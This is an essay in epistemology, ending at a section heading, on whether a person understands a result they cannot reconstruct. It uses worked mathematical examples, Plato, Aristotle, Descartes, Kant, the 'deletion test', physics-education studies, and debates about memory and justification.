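# Knowledge versus reasoning: can a person be credited with understanding a result they cannot reconstruct?

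## Having a result, knowing why it holds, and being able to reconstruct it

Epistemology, the study of knowledge, has for much of its modern history focused on what it takes for a person to know that a single statement is true. Towards the end of the twentieth century, a number of philosophers turned to understanding, which seems to require more. In mathematics, for example, anyone can learn a theorem from a book in a few seconds but may need years to see why it is true. Philosophers disagree about how much credit to give someone who has a true result but could not work it out again.

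A result is a statement that someone holds to be true, considered apart from the reasons for believing it. Theorems, formulas and claims about causes are examples.

### Four people and one formula

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

Four people have this formula. Anna memorised it at school, and can say at once that the first fifty odd numbers add up to 2,500. Ben can follow a proof of it when a friend shows him one. Carla can produce the proof herself on a blank sheet of paper. David can do that too, and can also adapt the proof to find the sum of the first n even numbers.

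The proof uses a square of dots. It starts with a single dot, which is a square of side one. Adding three dots, one to the right, one above and one in the corner between them, makes a square of side two. Adding five more, two up the side, two along the top and one in the corner, makes a square of side three. In the picture, each digit stands for a dot and gives the stage at which it is added.

```
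4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

Any square with k dots on a side grows to the next size when you add a border of k dots up the right-hand side, k along the top and one in the corner, which makes 2k + 1. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, 2k + 1 is 3, 5, 7 and so on, so each border uses the next odd number. Adding up the first n odd numbers therefore builds a square of side n, which has n² dots.

To add up the even numbers, David starts with a rectangle one dot high and two wide, since no square has two dots, and adds borders as before. Extending a rectangle k high and k + 1 wide takes k dots up the side, k + 1 along the top and one in the corner. That makes 2k + 2, the next even number. After n stages the rectangle is n high and n + 1 wide, so the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1).

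### What each of them has

Anna knows that the formula holds. Knowing that something holds means knowing that the statement is true, whether or not one knows why. On the traditional analysis, this requires a true belief and a justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, such as evidence, an argument or a reliable source. *Plato's Epistemology* (2020) gives the example of a person who hears a rumble outside an office window and knows that a construction worker's jackhammer is causing it, having seen the worker breaking up the walkway that morning. Anna has seen nothing comparable, so her justification is testimony, which is another person's spoken or written word taken as a ground for belief. People can know facts perfectly well through testimony, and most of what they know about history or distant countries rests on it.

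Still, Anna resembles the student in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* who memorises many facts from a textbook and understands very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) distinguishes understanding from knowledge, which can be easy to acquire and isolated. A person can find out that it is raining by opening their eyes, while knowing almost nothing about what rain is or why it falls. Understanding usually takes more work, and what a person understands is typically a set of connections.

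Suppose Ben's friend skips the dots and just tells him that the formula holds because each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next. If Ben believes this, he knows why the formula holds, because he knows a true statement of the form "p because q". He could know it on his friend's word alone and repeat it without seeing what borders have to do with sums. Understanding why means grasping how q makes p true or likely. Philosophers dispute whether understanding why is anything more than knowing why, and whether one person can pass it to another in words.

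In the actual case Ben has followed the proof, so his belief no longer rests on his friend's word, but it is less clear how much he has grasped. Avigad (2026) observes in *Mathematical Understanding* that it is not unusual for mathematicians to feel that they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. Avigad quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and that they do not think they have understood as long as the order seems arbitrary.

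One of Avigad's examples illustrates the complaint. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². The schoolbook proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²), subtracts 2abcd and adds it back, then rearranges the result into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Every step is correct, but the proof gives no reason for introducing 2abcd. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², so a sum of two squares is a norm, and a short calculation shows that multiplying two of these numbers multiplies their norms as well. The theorem then follows in one line. Both proofs justify the belief equally well, so what the second adds isn't justification. Ben's position similarly depends on which proof his friend showed him, and the proof with dots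 is a favorable example.

Carla can reconstruct the result, which means she can produce an argument for it herself, from premises she already holds and without looking it up. This demands less than discovering the result unaided. Carla may have seen the dots years ago, and she only needs to remember the idea of adding a border, since the counting is easy from there. Avigad reports a proposal by Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris that comes close to making reconstruction the test of understanding a proof. On their view, understanding a proof requires seeing it as carrying out a rational plan and being able to reconstruct the process that generates it.

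Carla might, however, be reciting. A person can memorise a proof word for word, as Anna memorised the formula, and on paper the recital looks the same as a reconstruction. To tell the difference, one could ask whether Carla could regenerate the formula if she forgot it. One could also give her David's problem, because a memorised proof about odd numbers doesn't help with even ones until she sees which parts to change.

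Avigad considers that sort of performance central, because understanding a proof includes being able to find it and others like it. On this view, a theory of mathematical understanding need only describe such abilities carefully. Avigad notes that many researchers in mathematics education instead treat what a student can do as an outward sign of an understanding that lies behind it. The disagreement matters less for David, who understands the result on either view, than for someone like Ben. If understanding consists of abilities, it comes in degrees and Ben has a little of it, but if abilities are only signs, he might have grasped the whole point of the dots and just be bad at producing proofs.

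### The boy, the road and the runaway statues

Plato drew a related distinction in the *Meno*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC. Meno, a young visitor to Athens, doubts that anyone can search for what they do not already know. Socrates answers by calling over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet, and so an area of four square feet, and asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be.

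The boy says that doubling the area means doubling the side. That gives a side of four feet, and Socrates gets him to see that the area would then be sixteen square feet, which is four times the original rather than twice. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates draws three more squares like the first, so that the four together make one large square of sixteen square feet, and cuts each of them in half from corner to corner. The four cuts enclose a tilted square in the middle. It contains four of the half-squares, and the original square contains two, so it has exactly twice the area. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

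In the translation on MIT OpenCourseWare, the boy answers the question about the side by pointing and saying "From this." He could hardly have given a number, because the diagonal is 2√2 feet long, which no fraction equals exactly.

Socrates claims to have taught the boy nothing and only asked questions, but he drew the extra squares and brought in the diagonals himself. Much like Ben, the boy has followed, one agreed step at a time, a proof that someone else chose. Socrates does not yet credit him with knowledge. He says the boy's true opinions are like a dream for now, and that the boy will know the matter as precisely as anyone only after being questioned many times and in many ways. Plato takes the episode to suggest that the soul learned everything before birth and is now recollecting it. The extra questioning makes sense even without that theory, because it would show whether the boy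 can do more than agree.

Later Socrates compares someone who has travelled the road to Larissa, a city in northern Greece, with someone who has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Both will get their companions there. To explain why knowledge is still prized above true opinion, he jokingly compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary craftsman, which ran away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions are useful while they stay, but they tend to escape, and are not worth much until someone ties them down by working out the reason, which turns them into knowledge.

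Anna's formula is an opinion of this sort. In a few years she may remember n² as n² + 1, or confuse it with the formula for even numbers, and she knows nothing that would let her correct the mistake. Carla can rebuild hers from the dots. But stability cannot be the whole benefit of knowing why the formula holds, since Anna could also preserve it on a card in her wallet and still be unable to say why it is true.

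### Why some scholars translate *episteme* as "understanding"

Plato says a tied-down opinion becomes *episteme*, which translators have usually rendered as "knowledge". On that reading, working out the reason is Plato's version of justification. *Plato's Epistemology* treats the match between *episteme* and "knowledge" as questionable. *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* argues that justification has no place in interpreting the dialogue. On its account, Socrates wants to see how a fact rests on the nature of the things involved, and "understanding" is the more charitable word for that. A person can be entirely justified in believing a formula, as Anna is, without understanding it in this sense.

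The historian of philosophy Myles Burnyeat made the most influential case for reading *episteme* as understanding, in both Plato and Aristotle. Aristotle holds that we have *episteme* of a thing when we know its explanation, know that this is its explanation, and know that the thing could not be otherwise. Burnyeat (1981), in *Aristotle on Understanding Knowledge*, points out that Aristotle denies that perception gives *episteme*, because perceiving something does not reveal why it is so, but does not deny that perception gives knowledge. Someone who watches the moon darken knows that it is darkening, but lacks *episteme* until they find out that the earth has come between it and the sun. English has an ordinary use of "understand" that fits. In an example from Burnyeat's *Episteme*, a teacher who asks whether a pupil understands the fact that winters get longer further from the equator takes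 the fact for granted and is asking about the reason.

Burnyeat's rough definition is that a person understands that p when, for some suitable q, they know that p because q. Taken alone, this amounts to knowing why, and Ben could meet it on his friend's word. Aristotle rules that out by requiring a demonstration, a deduction of the fact from more basic truths that explain it.

Lesher (2001), in *On Aristotelian Ἐπιστήμη as 'Understanding'*, objects to this translation because Aristotle sometimes uses the word for knowing one isolated truth, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. In its fullest sense, the word covers command of a whole subject down to its first principles, along with the skill to prove whatever in it can be proved. Lesher prefers "expert knowledge" or "disciplinary mastery". Those terms seem right for the fullest sense, which would exclude David,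 who has mastered one argument. "Understanding" is the better word for the lesser achievement that separates Carla and David from Anna.

### Two senses of credit

Crediting someone with a result can mean counting them as knowing or understanding it, or treating the success as their achievement, as one credits a goal to the player who scored it. Anna deserves credit in the first sense, at least for knowing that the formula holds, but very little in the second, since she is right mostly because of her teacher. Conversely, a child who adds up odd numbers for fun and notices the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16 deserves credit for the discovery, but cannot say why the pattern continues and has only four cases to suggest that it does.

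Plato may have thought that the two go together. In another dialogue, the *Theaetetus*, Socrates considers an Athenian jury that reaches the right verdict because skilled speakers have persuaded it. He says the jurors have a true belief but not knowledge, because the speakers had too little time to teach them the truth, and because only an eyewitness could know such things anyway. Burnyeat found that these reasons conflict, since the first implies that more time would have helped and the second implies that it would not. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that the eyewitness condition covers only certain facts, and that both reasons rest on the idea that a knower has to get things right through a capacity of their own. On his reading, the speakers produced the jurors' belief, whereas people who see or learn something do it for themselves. Nawar finds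 the same idea in the *Meno*, where Socrates insists that the boy answers for himself.

Few philosophers today would hold Anna's knowledge to that standard, since most of what people know would then no longer count as knowledge. The standard seems more plausible for understanding, because a teacher can give Anna the formula, but it is hard to see how anyone could understand it for her.

Her formula is also easy to check, so how she found it matters little. Many results are far harder to check, and then it matters a good deal whether a person has only the statement, a reason for it, or an argument they could produce again. Do they understand the result? And why should anyone else believe them, especially if they cannot show why they are right?

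## A formula learned by heart

At school Anna also learned the formula for solving quadratic equations, which have the form ax² + bx + c = 0:

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

When a teacher sets x² + 6x − 16 = 0, Anna puts a = 1, b = 6 and c = −16 into the quadratic formula. The part under the root comes to 36 + 64 = 100, so x is (−6 + 10)/2 or (−6 − 10)/2, which is 2 or −8. She works quickly and gets full marks on a page of these exercises, but she has no idea where the 4ac in the formula comes from.

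Carla has forgotten the formula, but she remembers that the trick is to complete a square. She pictures x² as a square of side x, and 6x as a strip x long and 6 wide. She cuts the strip lengthwise into two strips of width 3 and lays them along two sides of the square, like the borders of dots. That leaves a 3 by 3 gap in the corner, with an area of 9. Since x² + 6x is 16, the completed square has an area of 25, so x + 3 is 5 or −5, and x is 2 or −8. With letters in place of numbers, the same steps give Anna's formula.

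On an ordinary test the two look alike, except that Anna probably finishes first. But suppose she writes 2ac instead of 4ac. Her answers are about 1.12 and −7.12, and if she puts them back into the equation she will see that they are wrong, but she still can't correct the formula without a book.

### Other people's opinions

Some of the best-known philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries thought that people in Anna's position had gained very little. In the third of his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, from the 1620s, Descartes tells readers to ask what they can see clearly or deduce with certainty for themselves, not what other people have thought. Even if all authors were honest and agreed with one another, he argues, learning their teachings would not be enough. We would never become mathematicians by memorising all of other people's proofs unless we could also solve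 problems ourselves. He calls that kind of learning "historical rather than scientific". Anna has memorised less than Descartes imagines, since she has the formula without any proof. But his standard is too high as stated, because he asks for the aptitude to solve "any given problem", which no mathematician has.

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), says that we may as well hope to see with other people's eyes as to know things through their understanding. Having other people's opinions in our heads makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. He compares such opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it.

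Taken literally, this rules out all knowledge by testimony, so Anna would not even know that the formula holds. It is more convincing about understanding. Even there the comparison with fairy money is misleading, because Anna's formula works on every equation the teacher sets. She gets stuck only when she has to do something that nobody showed her.

In *The Architectonic of Pure Reason*, a chapter near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant classifies knowledge by how a person acquired it. Knowledge is historical if the person has only what was supplied from outside, and rational if the person drew it from principles. His example is a student who has learned the whole system of the philosopher Christian Wolff, including every definition and argument, but cannot find another definition if someone disputes one. Kant calls such a person a plaster cast of a living man. The student's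 knowledge is historical even if the system itself is entirely a work of reason.

That seems to describe Anna exactly, but Kant exempts mathematics. He says that mathematical knowledge counts as rational even when someone has memorized it, because people can reach it only through the principles of reason. He probably had in mind a pupil who follows the teacher's construction and so sees for herself that each step must hold. Anna followed no construction. She took the formula from her teacher just as the other student took his definitions from Wolff, so Kant's reason for the exemption does not seem to apply to her.

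### Would it grow back?

Kant's test was to dispute a definition and see whether the student could find another. *Truly Part Of You* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay by a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, recommends a more recent test, which is to ask of anything one seems to know, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?"

Yudkowsky compares this question to a test that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed for early AI programs. Programmers would store the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing such labels with meaningless codes to see whether the program still looked impressive. Usually, no one could have worked out from the program what the codes stood for. Yudkowsky thinks people store facts in the same way. Someone who hears from a physicist that light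 is waves might just as easily have believed that light is made of little curvy things, and would have expected nothing different to happen. If they forgot what the physicist said, they would have to ask again.

Yudkowsky also explains why this matters even to people who never forget anything. A shepherd counts his flock by dropping a pebble into a bucket when a sheep leaves the fold and taking one out when a sheep returns. An apprentice who has learned the routine without seeing how it works will not know what to do if he accidentally drops in an extra pebble. Whatever would let him reinvent the method would also let him fix it, which Anna couldn't do with her 2ac.

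*Understanding your understanding* (Barta, 2010) describes four levels of understanding, with regeneration at the top. One reader illustrated them with the sound of a racing car, which is higher as the car approaches and lower as it drives away. At level 0, a person says "That's the Doppler effect", and would have said so whatever the car had done. At level 1, they have a formula that predicts the pitch, but it isn't connected to anything else they know. At level 2, they also know that the car catches up with its own sound waves and so bunches them together. At level 3, they can work out the formula even if they have forgotten it.

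The working is short. Suppose a car's horn vibrates 400 times a second and sound travels at 340 metres a second. By the time the horn sends out a second wave, the first has travelled 85 centimetres. If the car is driving towards a bystander at 34 metres a second, it has covered 8.5 of those centimetres, so the waves reach the bystander 76.5 centimetres apart. At 340 metres a second, about 444 of them arrive every second, and the bystander hears a higher note.

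Barta recalls that at school he and his friends were all at level 1 on this subject. His friends considered that complete understanding, but he did not think it counted as understanding. When he asked why moving closer should squeeze the waves, they told him that it followed from the equations.

Another reader of Barta's post objected that the levels do not form a single ladder, because he or she had the level 2 explanation without the equation, and could probably have derived the equation given time and a computer to check it. Barta replied that people can be partway up a level, and that level 1 calls for a model that predicts correctly, with or without a standard equation. That is reasonable, but calculating and explaining are still separate abilities. Anna can calculate but can't explain, and some people have the opposite difficulty.

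In *Gears in understanding*, Valentine (2017) looks instead at how tightly the parts of a person's mental picture constrain one another. If the picture has "gears", a person who forgot one part could recover it from the rest. For example, a child adding 25 and 18 might carry the 1 only because the teacher said to. That child could easily imagine a world in which people don't carry and still get the right answer. If the child counted out 25 tokens and 18 tokens and got a total other than 43, they could conclude only that the method doesn't work on tokens. Someone who understands that the 1 stands for ten would know that they had made a mistake in the counting or the sum. Valentine says that pictures can have gears to different degrees, that those without gears are often useful, and that tight connections do not make a picture accurate.

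### A rule in place of a table

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) offers a philosophical theory that would explain why understanding goes with the ability to regenerate a result. On this theory, someone who understands a subject keeps a small core of information and can generate the rest when needed. One person understands a subject better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can produce more of the useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

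Someone could memorise a table of the first fifty sums of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 (1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on up to 2,500). The rule "square n" replaces the whole table. With it, the person can also recover a forgotten entry, catch a copying error such as 46 for 49, and continue past the end of the table to 2,601.

But Anna has that rule, and she is supposed to lack understanding. Wilkenfeld can reply that she understands the sums better than someone with only the table, and that Carla understands them better still. Carla's core is the idea that each odd number is a border, and from it she can produce the table, the rule and the reason for the rule. This reply works only if reasons count as useful information in the context. If only the totals are wanted, Anna and Carla understand the sums equally well on this theory. So compression distinguishes having a rule from seeing why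 it holds only when someone wants to know why.

Wilkenfeld remembers a fellow graduate student who, to save time in an exam, memorised an entire proof that a certain system of logic was sound, meaning that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers how the proof is organised and fills in the steps. Wilkenfeld admits that she would also be stuck if she forgot the rules of the system or how to do a proof by induction, but she can rebuild more of the proof than the student can while remembering less of it.

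Compressing knowledge can make it harder to recover, which is a problem for the deletion test. A reader called Nominull commented on Yudkowsky's essay that they learn as little as possible by rote and derive the rest, so their knowledge is already heavily compressed, and losing a few random pieces would soon put it beyond recovery. Perfect compression leaves no spare copies, so someone who kept only the core would do very well by Wilkenfeld's standard but badly on a test that deleted the core. People who understand a subject usually know the same thing by several routes, which is partly why they can recover it. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper, combines the two ideas by treating what a person understands as a network of connections that can itself be compressed.

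### Physics students who knew the rule

When the physicist Richard Feynman taught in Brazil, he met a whole class at level 1, or perhaps level 0. Bassalo (2019), in *Feynman, o Ensino de Física no Brasil e a Cerveja Brasileira*, places the class at a research centre in Rio de Janeiro, during Feynman's sabbatical from August 1951 to June 1952. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997, first published in 1985), Feynman says the students were future teachers taking their most advanced course on electricity and magnetism. He had given them strips of polaroid, which lets through light that vibrates in one direction and blocks light that vibrates at right angles to it. He asked how they could tell, with only one strip, which direction of vibration it lets through.

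Nobody knew, so he suggested they think of light reflected from the bay outside the window. Still nobody answered. Yet when he asked about Brewster's angle, they immediately recited that light reflected at this angle is completely polarised, and they could say in which direction. They had not realised that the water in the bay was a reflecting surface the rule applied to. When he told them to look at the bay through the strip and turn the strip, they were astonished to see the light change.

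Feynman told the story more than thirty years later and had collected no data. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, collected exam data and reported the results in *Peer Instruction* (1997). On one exam he set two problems about simple electric circuits. The conventional one asked for a current and a voltage in a circuit with several resistors, which students could find by writing down and solving the standard equations. The other showed three identical bulbs connected in a row to a battery, with a switch that could let current bypass the third. It asked how closing the switch would affect the brightness of each bulb, the current, the voltages and the power.

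The second problem needs almost no calculation. Closing the switch takes the third bulb out of the circuit, so it goes dark. The battery now drives current through two bulbs instead of three, so the current is 50% larger and the other two bulbs get brighter. Mazur's students averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the conventional problem and 4.9 on this one, which most physicists would call easier. About two in five did substantially worse on the bulb problem than on the conventional one.

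A result from one exam at one university could be due to an oddly worded question. Richard Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with about 6,500 students. Nearly all the students had taken the Force Concept Inventory, or the test that preceded it, at the start and end of the course. The inventory is a multiple-choice test that requires hardly any calculation, and its wrong options are common misconceptions. One question is about a heavy truck hitting a small car. Many students who can state Newton's third law, that two bodies push on each other equally hard, still answer that the truck pushes harder.

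Hake measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved. A class that rises from 40 to 55 per cent gains 15 of a possible 60 points, a score of 0.25. The 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures, laboratory work with step-by-step instructions and exams on standard problems averaged 0.23. The 48 courses in which students regularly had to work out an answer and discuss it with others or the teacher averaged 0.48.

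Teachers chose their own methods and volunteered their results, so the better courses may also have had more enthusiastic teachers, and teachers with disappointing scores may not have reported them. But whatever explains the gap, students in a typical traditional course learned to solve the textbook problems and made less than a quarter of the possible improvement on questions about what the same laws mean.

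### Can Anna tell?

The deletion test is a question people ask themselves, so it matters whether they answer it well. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants, who in the first study were Yale graduate students, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

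Their ratings fell after they tried to write the explanations, and rose again once they had read an expert's. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The fall was much smaller for other participants, who rated their knowledge of capital cities, and it did not appear for procedures such as baking or for the plots of films. People seem to judge fairly well whether they can recall a fact or carry out a routine, but badly whether they can explain a mechanism. Anna would probably be right to say that she can solve quadratic equations, but she would do well to try explaining the formula on paper before saying that she can explain it.

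Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment close to the deletion test, but they took away a tool instead of a memory. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey had four long mathematics sessions, each with a lesson from the teacher, practice problems, and then an exam without any aids. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students used their books and notes, some had a GPT-4 chat program that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest had a version instructed to give hints their teachers had prepared and not to give away the answer.

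Students with the ordinary chat program scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than those with books and notes, but 17 per cent lower on the exam. Students with the hints version scored 127 per cent higher on the practice problems than those who had practised without AI, and about the same on the exam. The students who had done worse did not think they had learned less.

The chat program got only about half of the practice problems right, so wrong answers may account for some of the harm, though today's models largely avoid such errors. The exam also tested whether students could solve standard problems, which is less than understanding them. Anna has this ability, and the students lacked it afterwards. But the hints matter for the question of reconstruction, because the students who had to produce the rest of the solution themselves kept about as much as those who had worked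 without AI. Many of those who could ask for the answer simply asked for it.

### How much to delete

Some knowledge cannot be reconstructed by anyone, so being unable to reconstruct it is not a fault. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that nobody can derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language from anything else. The same is true of a person's name or a country's capital. Mathematics also has conventions, such as multiplying before adding and calling the first coefficient a. The speed of sound has an explanation, but nobody can work out that it is 340 metres a second without some measurements. The reconstruction test makes sense only for results that depend on reasons, and only for the part that the reasons settle.

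Asking whether someone could regenerate a result also requires saying what knowledge they get to keep, since a mind that lost everything would have nothing from which to recover anything. Yudkowsky recognizes this, writing that "the deeper the deletion, the stricter the test." He thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he lost every proof of it. If he lost the theorem too, he could probably find the long side of a right triangle whose short sides were 3 and 4, as long as someone told him it was calculable. He is less sure that he could reinvent the idea of proof. One reader doubted that anybody ever invented it from scratch, since even Euclid built on looser, earlier arguments.

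With too deep a deletion, nobody understands anything difficult. Barta's top level asks for people who would rediscover what they know by their own methods, however much they had lost. Hardly any physicist would have discovered the theory of relativity alone, and plenty of them understand it. Reconstruction asks for much less than discovery, as one small piece of the theory shows. Einstein assumed that light has the same speed c for everyone. Picture a clock in which a flash of light travels up to a mirror at height L and back down, so that each tick takes 2L/c. If the clock flies past at speed v, a person on the ground sees the flash travel along two slanted lines. In the time t between ticks the clock moves vt sideways, so each slanted line has length ct/2 and is the long side of a right-angled triangle with short sides L and vt/2. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

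(ct/2)² = L² + (vt/2)²

and therefore t = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²). That is longer than 2L/c, so the moving clock runs slow. A good school pupil can rebuild this after hearing the assumption about light and the idea of the clock. Feynman had something similar in mind when he described his own way of studying. Physics Today's *How to teach me physics* (2017) quotes him as saying that he tried to understand things by creating them, though "not creating it one hundred percent": he would take a hint about the direction without remembering the details, and work those out.

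Another objection is that reconstructing a result is slower than recalling it. Alfred North Whitehead (1911), in *An Introduction to Mathematics*, argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them." He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which a general must save for the decisive moment. An engineer who completed the square for every quadratic equation would have less attention left for designing the bridge. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay learned a trick for the nine times table as a child, taking 9 × 8 as 70 + 2, and said that he was still slightly slower with nines than with the numbers he had learned by heart.

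Whitehead is right about the value of memorising, but he gives no reason to think that memorising a result amounts to understanding it. Memorising a result doesn't prevent someone from understanding it, either. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication tables up to 12 by heart and can also rebuild them from addition. The deletion test is about what a person could do if they lost the memorised version, so it doesn't settle whether they should use that version while they have it.

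Passing the test can also be misleading. Barta warns that people who already know an answer easily imagine they would have found it. Another of Yudkowsky's readers once started from basic algebra to help his daughter with an equation and ended up at the quadratic formula, but he said he could not tell how much faint memories had guided him. People can also reconstruct mistakes. Someone who forgot every physics lesson would soon conclude again, from ordinary experience, that the truck pushes harder than the car. Rebuilding a belief shows that it fits with the person's other beliefs, but counts towards understanding only if the starting points are true and the steps are valid.

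Being unable to reconstruct a result does not prove that someone lacks understanding. Ben, who followed his friend's proof with the dots, may be unable to produce it tomorrow, but he still saw something that Anna has never seen. The philosopher Alison Hills counts following an explanation among the abilities that make up understanding, along with constructing and modifying one.

A weaker version of the test still works. Suppose a person loses the result and any derivation of it they have stored, but keeps the rest of what they know. They are told the question, with a hint about the direction if the idea was hard to find in the first place. The test is whether they can rebuild the result, and can still do so after a detail is changed, such as swapping the odd numbers for even ones. Someone who has only memorised the derivation will usually fail when the detail changes. For any result that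 rests on reasons, success is strong evidence that the person understands it, and the smaller the hint, the stronger the evidence.

Anna fails the reconstruction test for both of her formulas. She knows they are true and can apply them, which is useful and would get her through most exams. But if someone drew her the square with the missing corner and left her to work out the rest, she might pass the test by the end of the afternoon.

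## A proof once worked through and since forgotten

Twenty years ago, as a student, Eva proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Primes are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, such as 2, 3 and 5. Her proof was correct and she understood every line, but now she remembers only that the theorem is true. Frank read the theorem in a popular book at about the same time and has never seen a proof. He too remembers only that it is true.

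If someone asks them about it today, they give the same answer with the same confidence, and neither can add anything. Frank is in much the same position as Anna, who never had a reason for believing it in the first place. Eva's position is harder to judge, because she once had about the best reason a person can have for believing a theorem, and it is unclear whether that still counts for anything now that she has forgotten it.

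In *Meditation V* (1641), Descartes says that while he attends to the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, he cannot help believing it. When he turns to something else, he can begin to doubt it even if he remembers having seen it clearly, since he might have made a mistake or been tricked by some powerful being. He answers that God exists and is no deceiver, so whatever he once saw clearly is true, even when he is no longer thinking about the proof. *Descartes, Meditations V*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario, adds that such a God would not have given him a memory so bad that he could go over a proof many times and still be hopelessly wrong.

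But Descartes also has to prove that God exists. He cannot keep that proof in mind while he does geometry, so he seems to have to rely on his memory before he can show that it is reliable. Few philosophers now accept his solution, but the worry arises even without a powerful deceiver, because by the end of any proof longer than a few lines, people are no longer thinking about the beginning.

### Broccoli and the Punic Wars

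Most of what people remember is like Eva's theorem in this respect. In a well-known example by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her, and reasonably believes it. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she learned it and has come across nothing else on the subject. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. He thinks it would not be justified if she had read it in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, even though she would say the same things about broccoli and trust her memory just as much. If Goldman is right, whether Sally's belief is justified depends partly on a source she can no longer remember.

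Tyler Burge can explain this, because he holds that memory preserves a belief's original justification. *Content preservation* (Burge 1993) starts from Descartes' remark that in a long deduction we no longer see all the links at once and only remember having gone through them. Burge gives up Descartes' claim that the result is certain, but agrees that we still know it by demonstration and a priori, that is, by reasoning alone.

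His main argument concerns long proofs, in which someone might establish a premise on page one and use it on page nine. If their justification had lapsed in between, they would have to prove the premise again, and by then they would no longer be thinking about the others. So unless memory carries justification forward, nobody could be justified in believing the conclusion of a long argument. Burge later extended this to beliefs that people keep outside any argument. On his view, Eva still has the justification that a proof provides, and Frank has whatever his book gave him. Christensen and Hilary Kornblith (1997) objected that memory reconstructs as well as stores, and that we can find out how well it does this only by observation. If so, every inference that takes time rests partly on observation.

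McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, raises a different problem. Suppose you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because your six-year-old son told you so, and you have long forgotten who told you. Hannibal died more than thirty years before that war began. If a remembered belief is only as justified as it was when you formed it, you are irrational to keep this one. But it feels just like the true things you remember about Rome and Carthage, and it would be very odd to drop it and keep those.

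Cases like this favour the view, defended by Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, that only present evidence counts. On this view Eva and Frank are equally justified, since the theorem seems familiar and true to each of them, and each has good reason to trust their own memory. Eva's old proof makes a difference only if she remembers that she once had one. The fact that she proved the theorem as a student is then evidence for her, and Frank could use it too if he knew about it.

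McGrath doubts that people have enough evidence of this kind. He is more confident that there were three Punic Wars than that it will rain later in the week, although he has just seen the forecast and can offer very little evidence for the number of wars. One reply is that the experience of seeming to remember is itself evidence, but many memories come with no special experience, and at any moment people have thousands of beliefs that they are not recalling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes another difficulty, due to Thomas Kelly. Two people work through the same long argument and finish in the same state of mind, but one of them made a serious mistake on the way. It is hard to believe that they are equally justified, but they must be if justification depends only on a person's present state of mind.

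Jennifer Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argues that memory can also create justification, against the common assumption that it only preserves what other sources have supplied. In one of her cases, which Fernández (2019) discusses in *Memory as an epistemically generative source*, a person sees something while thinking about something else, and comes to believe it only on remembering it later. Other cases involve doubts that a person has forgotten. Suppose Eva's teacher had wrongly told her that her proof had a gap, and she went on believing the theorem out of stubbornness. Her belief was unreasonable then, but now that she has forgotten the remark, she has no reason left to doubt the theorem, and on Lackey's view she can be justified in believing it.

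In *Preserving Preservationism*, Senor replies that if people lose no justification when they forget the evidence for a belief, they should gain none when they forget the evidence against it. Lackey does not accept that the two have to match. It seems strange that a bad memory could improve Eva's justification, but it would also be strange to tell her to stop believing a theorem because of a remark that no one remembers.

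McGrath suggests a way to keep both intuitions. Whether it is reasonable for someone to keep believing something depends on how things look to them now, and he thinks that already having a belief is some reason to keep it until there is a special reason to drop it. Whether they know it also depends on how they came to believe it. This seems to me right about the two Sallys. They are equally reasonable, but only the one who read the newspaper knows that broccoli is good for her. Eva and Frank are both reasonable, and both know that there are infinitely many primes, since a sound proof and a careful book are both good ways of finding out.

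### A note in her own handwriting

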